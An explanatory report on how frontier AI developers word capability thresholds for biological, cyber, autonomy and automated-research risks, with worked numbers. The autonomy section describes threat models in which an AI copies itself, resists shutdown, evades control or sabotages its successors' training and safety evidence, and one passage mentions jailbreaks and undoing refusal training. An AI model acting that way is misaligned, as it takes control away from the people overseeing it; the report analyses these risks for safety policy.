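# Critical capability levels for frontier AI models: how thresholds are defined and what they trigger

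## What a capability threshold is and what a complete rule contains

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that could lead to severe harm if an AI model had it and its developer added no safeguards. A common example is the ability to coach a person with little scientific training through making a biological weapon. AI companies publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for testing their most capable models for severe risks and responding to the results. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs), while OpenAI has a High and a Critical threshold for each kind of danger it tracks.

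A frontier model is, roughly, one of the best general-purpose models of its day. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted a definition that covers general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best existing models, according to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed.

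Developers test for dangerous abilities because they do not pick a model's abilities one by one. The knowledge of laboratory biology that makes a model useful to a medical researcher can also help someone grow a pathogen. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the non-profit evaluator METR expected the useful and dangerous abilities to arrive together. Safeguards can hold back the dangerous part, but Holden Karnofsky describes two ways around them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding a pattern of dialogue that gets it to break its rules. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can also undo its training to refuse. A company that discovered a dangerous ability only after publishing the weights could not take them back.

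Thresholds describe abilities mainly because a company has to know what it is looking for before anyone gets hurt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that protection against biological, chemical or serious cyber attacks may need a long lead time. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main paths by which a model could cause harm, then defines the critical capability level (CCL) as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. For instance, many biological attacks are out of amateurs' reach because they lack the knowledge. A model that can supply that knowledge has the ability DeepMind is worried about, whether or not any amateur has used it.

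The definition also deliberately excludes safeguards and covers what the model could do without them. A model can therefore be above a threshold and still be reasonably safe to release if its safeguards work. Several companies took roughly this position in 2025, when they released new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

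### Ability, risk and computing power

Thresholds can also measure things other than ability. The simplest alternative is a compute threshold, which counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives both figures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute as a trigger for early intervention because the count is objective and developers can estimate it before training begins. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A fixed threshold will miss some small, dangerous models and catch some large, harmless ones, so the Frontier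 Model Forum would use it at most as a first filter.

A risk threshold goes to the other extreme and limits the harm itself, by its probability and its severity. Aviation has them. Regulators there set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they have decades of flights to calculate it from. The equivalent for AI misuse would start from a sum like the one that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use for each route to an attack:

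expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals attempt some kind of cyberattack 200 times a year, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $50 million in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 300 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $300 million a year. A risk threshold would determine whether the additional $200 million is too much.

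The same ability can also produce quite different risks depending on how the model is released, which a capability threshold does not account for. Anterola and colleagues account for it by multiplying the AI-enabled harm by a release factor. The factor is 1 for public access through an online service, falls below 1 when only vetted users have access, and can exceed 1 when anyone can download the weights.

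Companies generally do not use risk thresholds, mostly because nobody can set the numbers with any confidence. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber figures as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to support a numerical limit for biological weapons. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) found that companies had thresholds based on what models can do and apparently none based on estimated risk. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that explicit numerical risk thresholds were still not typical of company frameworks, in contrast with aviation and nuclear power. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, but they do not specify a probability.

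The capability threshold therefore prevailed as a compromise. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can check a model for that ability far more easily than they can estimate how many people will die because of it, and the ability is much more closely tied to the harm than the number of training operations is.

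### Where the frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in September 2023, calling it a "responsible scaling policy". Under such a policy, a developer states what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to deploy models or make them more capable until the protections improve. METR wanted each policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Part of the appeal was political, because people who thought catastrophic abilities were close could expect the policy to stop a developer in time, while those who thought them distant could expect it to require little beyond some testing. METR said it did not intend these policies to replace regulation.

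Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials, with stricter security and deployment measures at each higher level. Anthropic also promised to pause deployment and development when necessary, a pledge it has since dropped. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. According to Karnofsky's summary of that version, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it graded medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it graded high or lower. DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, with CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

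The practice gained some international standing days later, on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. Each company undertook to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and describe the process the company would follow if a model met or exceeded them. Each company also undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation (a measure that lowers risk) could keep the risk below the threshold.

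The voluntary Seoul commitments let companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use it, as long as someone could assess whether a model had breached them. By December 2025 four more companies had joined, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from v1.0 to v3.4.

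### The parts of a complete rule

The Seoul text asks for a threshold and a process to follow once a model reaches it. Together these form what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. This wording leaves open questions that someone at the company would need answered to act on it, such as who determines that the model has X and how good Y has to be.

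The table below fills in those details for an imaginary company, using invented numbers. Its structure is partly based on METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy that developers can adapt. "SL3" is a level on the research institute RAND's scale for how well model weights are protected. METR uses it to mean security that would stop most malicious attackers.

| Part | Text of the invented rule |
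|---|---|
| Ability | The model can guide a person with one year of university biology through making a known pathogen that could kill thousands of people. |
| Test | In a laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in organism, 40 novices who use the model complete the tasks at least twice as often as 40 novices who have only a search engine. |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety rules on the result within five working days. The product team cannot overrule the finding. |
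| Response | The company answers detailed questions about pathogens only for vetted researchers, blocks them for everyone else, and keeps the weights under SL3 security. |
| Deadline | SL3 security is in place within 14 days of the ruling. The limits on access take effect before anyone outside the company can use the model. |
| Standard | An outside team attacks the blocks for 1,000 hours and finds no single method that defeats them on most of a list of 100 forbidden questions. |
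| Fallback | If the security is late or the outside team succeeds, the company does not release the model, withdraws it from all staff except the safety team, and trains nothing more capable until it has met the standard. |

The ability and the test need separate entries because nobody can test the ability directly, which would mean asking volunteers to build and release a weapon. Karnofsky lists substitutes, ranging from laboratory work on a non-dangerous proxy to written questions about biology. The written questions are quick and cheap but much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably lacks the ability, while one that passes may or may not have it. Companies therefore often set an alert threshold, a test result some way below the capability threshold that warns them they may soon reach it. In its first framework, DeepMind aimed to repeat its early warning tests after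 every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms and data) and every three months of fine-tuning, and to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning before the next round was due.

Tests of this kind often give unclear results, so it matters who is responsible for interpreting them. In at least one place, METR's specimen requires both a governance board and an outside organization to approve a safety case before a company lets its own staff use a model that can do substantial AI research. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that the model is safe enough for that use.

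The deadline in the invented rule has two parts because a thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, but a customer can misuse the model only after release. METR accordingly groups its measures by whether they must be in place before the model is developed, before it is deployed internally (used inside the company), or before it is released to outsiders.

The standard is perhaps the easiest part to forget. "We will filter dangerous requests" describes a response but sets no standard, so a list of twenty banned words would satisfy it. In the biological case, the specimen policy requires that testers find no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of attacks. Some risk, called residual risk, will remain even after that, but a stated standard lets an outsider check whether the company has done what it promised.

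Fallbacks vary widely in severity. In Karnofsky's worked example, a developer that cannot put the mitigations in place should not deploy the model or even store it. DeepMind's first framework offered a choice between pausing deployment or development and adding further protocols, such as more precise tests. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, work could continue with temporary protections. If the company could not implement the required safeguards at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were ready.

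Now delete every row of the table except the ability. What remains is this:

> The model can guide a person with one year of university biology through making a known pathogen that could kill thousands of people.

The single sentence is a good capability threshold, arguably clearer than some real ones. But suppose the company plans to launch on Friday and learns on Tuesday that 12 of the 40 novices with the model completed the laboratory tasks, against 5 of the 40 without it. The full rule would stop the launch, because the result is more than double, the head of safety has a ruling to make, and the outside team could not finish 1,000 hours of attacks by Friday unless it was very large or had already started. If the company had only the single sentence, everyone there could agree that the model has the ability and still launch it on Friday without breaking any rule.

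A complete rule also contains a mitigation plan, which states which mitigations apply, by when and to what standard, who decides, and what happens if they are not ready. A framework can contain only some of these parts. The first version of DeepMind's framework described abilities, promised tests with a definite pass mark, and set out five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards, but it did not match those levels to the critical capability levels (CCLs). DeepMind left the matching to a later edition and wrote that it would "formulate a response plan" once a model passed the early warning tests. Someone reading the framework in May 2024 could find out which biological abilities worried the company, but not which security level a model with those abilities would get.

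## How thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber misuse are worded

A misuse threshold starts with a particular attacker and a particular harm. For example, the attacker might have a biology degree but little laboratory experience, and the harm might be an attack with a known pathogen that kills thousands of people. The next step is to list what the attacker would have to do, which is roughly to plan the attack, obtain materials, produce the agent and release it. The threshold then describes the least help from a model that would get the attacker past the step that stops such a person today.

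Some invented numbers show why the choice of step matters. Give the attacker a 50% chance of planning the attack properly, then a 40% chance of obtaining the materials, a 1% chance of producing the agent and a 50% chance of releasing it:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.001, or one chance in 1,000

A model that made the planning perfect would only double the overall chance of success, to one in 500, while one that raised the chance of completing production from 1% to 20% would raise the overall chance to one in 50. The threshold should therefore be based on help with production, and a model that is only good at planning should stay below it.

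Google DeepMind derives its CCLs in this way, defining each as a "minimal set of capabilities". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version appeared in April 2026, shows the derivation in more detail. It starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes, gives one or more scenarios that could lead to each, and adds examples of the abilities a model would need, such as summarizing technical material so that a non-expert can follow it. Meta is withholding the detailed steps of each scenario while it works out how to balance transparency against security.

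The same reasoning explains why some dangers have no threshold. Meta sets none for nuclear weapons because an attacker's main obstacle is a lack of materials, which a model's expert advice does not supply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets no threshold for nuclear and radiological threats, leaving them as a subject for research. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or irreparable. DeepMind's threshold, by contrast, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

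### Biological and chemical weapons

The table compares the wording in the current versions of four frameworks: Anthropic's from July 2026, DeepMind's and Meta's from April 2026, and OpenAI's from April 2025. The baseline is what each company compares the model's help with.

| Threshold | Actor | Ability | Baseline | Scale of harm | Words left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | None stated | "Catastrophic damages" | "Significantly", "serious potential" |
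| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Takes the place of a scarce world-leading specialist, from design to deployment | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | "Functionally substitute" |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Gives meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | More frequent terror attacks with known agents | "Meaningful" |
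| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enables the expert to develop a new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle by itself | None stated | Possibly millions of deaths | "Highly dangerous" |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Gives them uplift in "reference scenarios" | No generative AI | "Severe" | "Reference scenarios", "severe" |
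| Google DeepMind, CBRN tracked capability level (TCL) | The same | The same, with a material risk of attack | No generative AI | "Significant but not severe" | "Material", "significant" |
| Meta, first outcome | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Contributes substantially to their acquiring known weapons | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | "Medium-impact" | "Material factor", "medium-impact" |
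| Meta, second and third outcomes | Well-resourced, highly skilled groups | Contributes substantially to their making a known weapon, or a biological one with new capabilities | The same | "High-impact" | "Material factor", "high-impact" |

Most of the companies set one threshold for models that could help amateurs with known weapons and another for models that could help experts with new ones. OpenAI gives a general reason for the split. Its High threshold marks a large increase in an existing danger, while its Critical threshold marks a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

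The companies agree most closely on the threshold for helping amateurs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the frameworks of six members, including Amazon and Microsoft. With slight variations, all six companies assess whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum also acknowledged that nobody had defined "significant", so each company has to decide how much help is too much.

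Small differences in wording can determine whether a model meets a threshold. OpenAI's High threshold is about creating a threat, whereas Anthropic's lower threshold requires help with both making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it. A model that could guide a novice through producing a weapon but couldn't help with releasing it would meet OpenAI's threshold but might not meet Anthropic's.

Until May 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It did not define "significantly". As Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic conceded in April that many existing models already gave "significant help" if the wording was read literally. It did not think those models posed the danger it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the text.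 Under the new version, the test is whether the model can replace a specialist of whom there are only hundreds in the world, which at least gives an assessor something definite to look for. Anthropic also reduced the level of harm required, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it.

Anthropic's lower threshold has become vaguer. The wording that the Frontier Model Forum reproduced in May 2025 compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. The current wording omits the comparison and the time limit. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold.

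DeepMind's wording has changed in the same way. In early 2025 its threshold referred to help with "dual-use scientific protocols" (laboratory methods with both peaceful and harmful uses) and to a "mass casualty event". The current threshold refers to "reference scenarios" and harm at "severe scale", but DeepMind publishes neither the scenarios nor a figure for "severe". So although DeepMind defines a CCL as a minimal set of capabilities, its CBRN level doesn't specify any. DeepMind looked for the step that stops an attacker, but outsiders can't tell which step it found. The tracked capability level (TCL), which DeepMind added in April 2026 to catch lesser harms, covers a range of harm whose lower and upper limits are both undefined.

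OpenAI is the only one of the four to put general numbers on severe harm. To count as severe, the harm must kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic gives a rough measure by comparing harm to COVID-19, but only for novel weapons. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harm, such as an existential threat or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deliberately does not adopt a statutory definition.

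Meta also has levels called High and Critical, but defines them differently from OpenAI. A model is High at Meta if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any of the amateur or expert scenarios. It is Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed setting. The second condition for Critical depends partly on whether safeguards work, which most capability thresholds leave out. Until April 2026, Meta used "uniquely enable" as its main test. It defines a unique enabler as an "essential controlling factor" in the outcome and a substantial contributor as a "material factor", so the thresholds now also cover models that help an attacker without being indispensable.

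### Uplift depends on the baseline

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person or group could do without it. It therefore depends on what "without it" means, and the same model can provide a lot of uplift or very little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company tests novices on harmless laboratory tasks:

| What the novices have | Tasks completed | Uplift from the new model, at 40% |
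|---|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 | 10% | 4 times |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 20% | 2 times |
| The best rival models on sale now | 30% | 1.3 times |

If the company regards a doubling as significant, the same new model crosses the threshold when compared with either of the older baselines, but not when compared with current rivals.

A baseline that moves with the market can also hide a steady rise. If each generation is 1.3 times as helpful as the last, no single release looks like a doubling, but after three releases novices are getting 2.2 times as much done. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as the main argument for fixing the baseline at a particular year, since a "shifting goalpost" can mask a dangerous increase in absolute ability. It also warns that a fixed baseline may be too inflexible in the long run, because the world keeps changing after the chosen year. If everyone can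 already get the same help from a free model, withholding one more model achieves less than the comparison with 2021 would suggest. That seems to me a reason to consider the market when deciding on a response, but a poor reason to deny that the model has the ability.

OpenAI's 2021 tools and DeepMind's world without generative AI are nearly the same baseline, because few people used chatbots in 2021. Meta's baseline is less clear. Its framework counts an outcome as a danger only if people could not achieve it without general-purpose AI, but its definition of an uplift study gives the control group textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". In the invented test, the first rule corresponds to the 10% row and the second to something like the 30% row.

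### Cyberattacks

The cyber thresholds repeatedly use the terms "exploit" and "zero-day". An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

| Threshold | Actor | Ability | Baseline | Scale of harm | Words left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None stated | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None stated | More and larger attacks of existing kinds | "Reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
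| OpenAI, Critical | No human needed, or one who supplies only a goal | Finds zero-days and builds working exploits in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | None stated | Possible "catastrophe" from a single actor | "Many", "hardened", "novel" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | None stated | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks | No generative AI | "Severe" | "Sufficient", "high impact", "severe" |
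| Meta, first outcome | None stated | Breaks into a network with typical defences for much less money or time | No frontier AI | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | "Significantly less", "significant" |
| Meta, second outcome | None stated | Finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find | No frontier AI | The same | "Popular", "significantly less" |
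| Meta, third outcome | None stated | Automates fraud, extortion and scams on a large scale | No frontier AI | The same | "Significantly scaled" |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | | | | |

Cyber thresholds barely mention the attacker, whereas biological thresholds have to specify who is getting help because an expert needs less of it than a novice. In cyber, the companies are worried about models that do much of the work themselves. OpenAI's Critical level explicitly covers a model that works without human intervention or from only a "high level desired goal".

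The larger difference is that OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while DeepMind's level depends on how much extra harm would follow. A tester could in principle observe the abilities OpenAI describes, but applying DeepMind's level requires estimating what criminals would do with the model. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can therefore meet OpenAI's definition of High without yet reaching DeepMind's level. They also found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at DeepMind or Anthropic.

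OpenAI's wording is still far from exact. The first half of Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI does not say how many systems that means, or whether a model that finds only the most serious flaws would qualify. This imprecision matters more now that OpenAI has found that a model, Astra, has reached the level. Meta is more specific in one place, where it refers to a month of work by an expert team, a quantity that people can at least debate with evidence.

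Anthropic's policy has no row for cyber. An earlier version mentioned attacks that a model could significantly enhance or automate, including by finding new chains of zero-days. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote then that such abilities could pose serious risks but that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in the February 2026 rewrite without settling the question. The current policy gives no reason specific to cyber, though it states a general preference for staying focused on the catastrophic risks the company prioritizes most. Anthropic may consider most cyberattacks too small to qualify, but that is only a guess.

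Only Google DeepMind also has a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes situations, and if severe extra harm could reasonably follow. DeepMind calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially. Meta's threshold for scams partly overlaps with this level, but applies only where the result is large-scale casualties or financial loss.

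### One model, four answers

A hypothetical model can break into an ordinary mid-sized company's network and copy its files without human help in three out of ten attempts. It uses known flaws and familiar methods. It sets off standard alarms every time, but the victims often react too late. Analysts expect criminals with access to the model to cause $5 billion more damage a year than they would in a world without generative AI.

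Under OpenAI's framework, this model is High because it automates an operation from end to end, provided the target company's network counts as "reasonably hardened". The $5 billion in damage is well below OpenAI's figure for severe harm, but the wording of the High threshold does not require a damage estimate. The model is not Critical because it finds no zero-days and invents no new kind of attack.

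Under DeepMind's framework, three successes in ten are not enough to determine whether the model has reached the CCL. DeepMind's assessors must also decide whether $5 billion a year is "severe". If they set the threshold at $1 billion, the model has reached the CCL. If they use OpenAI's figure of hundreds of billions, the model falls far short, and DeepMind has no lower tracked capability level (TCL) for cyber that would cover it.

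Meta could reasonably rate this model "moderate or lower", although its first scenario sounds like a description of the model. Meta's example of a High result is a complete intrusion into a realistic corporate network that triggers no alerts, and this model triggers them every time. Anthropic has no corresponding threshold.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that evaluators had tested on the same simulated attack, TLO, a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber protocol, so it did not require the company to take precautions, though Anthropic was free to do so.

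### A proposed common minimum

In response to such mismatches, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, proposes a minimum that all companies would share and outsiders could check. Each company could still set stricter thresholds.

The proposed cyber thresholds have three levels: assisted multi-step operations, autonomous discovery of flaws, and autonomous intrusion into well-defended targets. A model reaches the lowest level when it completes the TLO attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and a number of trials chosen in advance. The budget has to be fixed because models perform better with more tokens. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

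The dividing line is zero because no model from before 2026 had completed the attack. People could dispute a line at, say, a 5% success rate by asking why it was not 4% or 6%. I find this persuasive evidence that something changed in early 2026, but weaker evidence that severe harm begins at that point, because a first success on a simulated network shows little about how well real companies defend themselves.

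The statistical test is also flawed. Anterola and colleagues try to keep the result from depending on one lucky run by requiring the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, but a single success always meets that requirement. One completion in ten, for example, gives a lower bound of about 0.25% at the usual 95% confidence level. A single success would not be enough if the lower bound had to be above 5%. Mythos Preview would still cross the threshold, with a lower bound of about 26%, but GPT-5.5 would not, with about 2.5%. The choice of 5% would again need to be justified.

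The paper also uses the formula of attempts, success and harm to estimate damage in dollars. It starts from global cybercrime damage of roughly $500 billion a year (with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion) and estimates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. Nearly three quarters of that increase comes from phishing and other mass-market crime. The calculation assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If defenders cancelled out the whole mass-market part, about $18 billion would remain.

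Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion in California's SB 53. To get down to $1 billion, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them. The comparison is loose because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs totals a year of mostly small crimes. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, including how much each form of restricted access reduces exposure. They present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test and say the lowest rung would still hold if the dollar figures changed. This caution is sensible because $68 billion is too uncertain to support a threshold by itself.

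Anterola and colleagues specify a floor for biological misuse, but no working version exists. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage, as in the example at the start of this section. Their floor would count uplift at acquisition, formulation and delivery, where materials and hands-on skill still stop people. Models already score near the ceiling on questions about planning, so a floor that counted any improvement would be reached without much change in the real danger. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, with a range of uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated runs. The floor would be reached if, at the 90th percentile of the runs, the overall chance of success rose by more than a ratio set in advance.

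Their example of that ratio is a doubling, which they take from Anthropic's own trials and do not derive from expected harm. They also caution that multiplying by a single low probability for obtaining materials makes the whole attack look harder than it is, because an attacker who fails by one route may succeed by another. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a combined chance of 19%. The physical stages may also become easier, because laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are starting to take over some of the skilled work.

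In cyber, researchers can correct a bad estimate against breach reports and simulated attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have almost nothing to check experts' estimates against, and no one has yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates the floor needs. Even with those estimates, the floor would be far above the legal definition of catastrophe in SB 53, which starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anterola and colleagues designed the floor for mass-casualty attacks because the companies write about attacks on that scale.

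## How thresholds for autonomy and automated AI research are worded

A misuse threshold describes how much a model could help an attacker. Companies also set thresholds for two dangers that don't require an attacker. The first is that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might work against the people who run it. The second is that models might speed up AI research so much that new dangers arise before anyone has prepared for them.

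Faster AI research does no direct harm, but it makes other risks worse. Anterola and colleagues point out that defences against today's models may fail against next year's, and that researchers may understand the new models less well. They estimated expected harm for cyberattacks but did not try to for faster research, because nothing like it has happened before.

Autonomy and automated AI research can both become dangerous before a model is released. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen is fairly harmless until it leaves the company, but a model that does AI research works inside the company from the start. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to appear first at AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

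The companies also measure something different for AI research than for misuse. Evaluators testing for misuse have to allow for criminals who may put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the evaluators did. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it may judge whether models have reached its research levels partly from its own rate of progress. It also expects any acceleration to come from groups of models built into researchers' workflows, so a test of one model by itself could miss it.

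### From self-replication to research and sabotage

The early frameworks focused on a different scenario, usually called autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI describes it as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated this ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards.

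In October 2024, Anthropic reduced its replication threshold to a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get more testing, and the company would prepare stronger safeguards faster, but those safeguards would not apply automatically. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It no longer thought that replication, at the level it had first considered, called for the stricter safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split in March 2025 into one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The current policy has rows for automated research and misaligned systems, but none for replication.

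OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split its "Model Autonomy" category into three. It kept High and Critical thresholds for AI self-improvement because it considered a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration a plausible and possibly irreparable danger. It moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a list of research subjects because it did not yet understand those threats well enough. DeepMind's first framework had a CCL for autonomy, but its current one has only a lower tracked capability level (TCL) for models that might evade control.

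A reasonable argument for the change is that a model that has copied itself to a rented server still has to find money and avoid detection before it can do much damage, whereas a model that writes an AI company's training code already has the company's permission to access something valuable.

### Anthropic's threshold, clause by clause

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now the company assesses only AI research, because today's models are probably best suited to that field, progress in it is easier to assess, and a large enough acceleration there could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

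Models can meet the threshold in either of two ways, by being able to replace the researchers or by accelerating progress.

The replacement test requires that models could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, for example, models that could do all their work for up to $5 billion a year would meet the test. Anthropic does not have to replace anyone, but the models must be able to do the whole job. A system that could run every experiment but needed people to choose the experiments would not meet the test.

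The acceleration test has more parts:

| Part of the test | What it means |
|---|---|
| Anthropic observes or expects the change | A forecast is enough |
| AI progress runs at double the rate | The gain is in AI's capabilities overall, not in a single skill |
| The doubling holds against two baselines | Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations |
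| Automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling | More staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity would not count |
| Further acceleration seems likely | A one-off jump would not count |

Automation needs to be only a plausible cause of the doubling, but further acceleration has to be likely. The standard for further acceleration was lower until recently. In April 2026 the wording was only "could lead to", as reproduced by Anterola and colleagues.

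### Why doubled progress means 81 times and not 18

Anthropic defines doubled progress as two ordinary years' progress in one year. Its example of an ordinary year combines three times as much computing power with algorithms that are three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9 times the "effective scaleup"

Another ordinary year would multiply that result by nine again:

9 × 9 = 81 times

Progress of this kind compounds, so a year of doubled progress has to deliver two ordinary years' worth, which is nine times nine, or 81 times. Doubling the nine gives only 18 times, which a company would reach after about 16 months at the ordinary rate.

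Automated AI researchers can improve algorithms quickly, but they cannot build chip factories at the same speed. If computing power in this example still grows only threefold in the year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach the total of 81 (3 × 27). That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so the pace of algorithmic work would have to triple for overall progress to double.

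Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is a different matter, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Suppose a typical project takes twelve months, of which researchers spend six thinking and writing code and six waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. Assistants that make the researchers twice as fast cut the project to nine months:

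3 + 6 = 9 months, so algorithms improve a third faster

If computing power grows as before, total progress for the year is about 13-fold instead of ninefold. That is roughly fourteen months' progress in twelve, far short of doubling the pace.

Many of the figures companies publish about their use of AI measure input. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Kahn describes the 3.1 days as research output, but OpenAI described them as effort. The agents may have spent many of those days on work that nobody would have paid a person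 to do. The figure is good evidence that OpenAI's research has changed, but it doesn't show whether progress has doubled.

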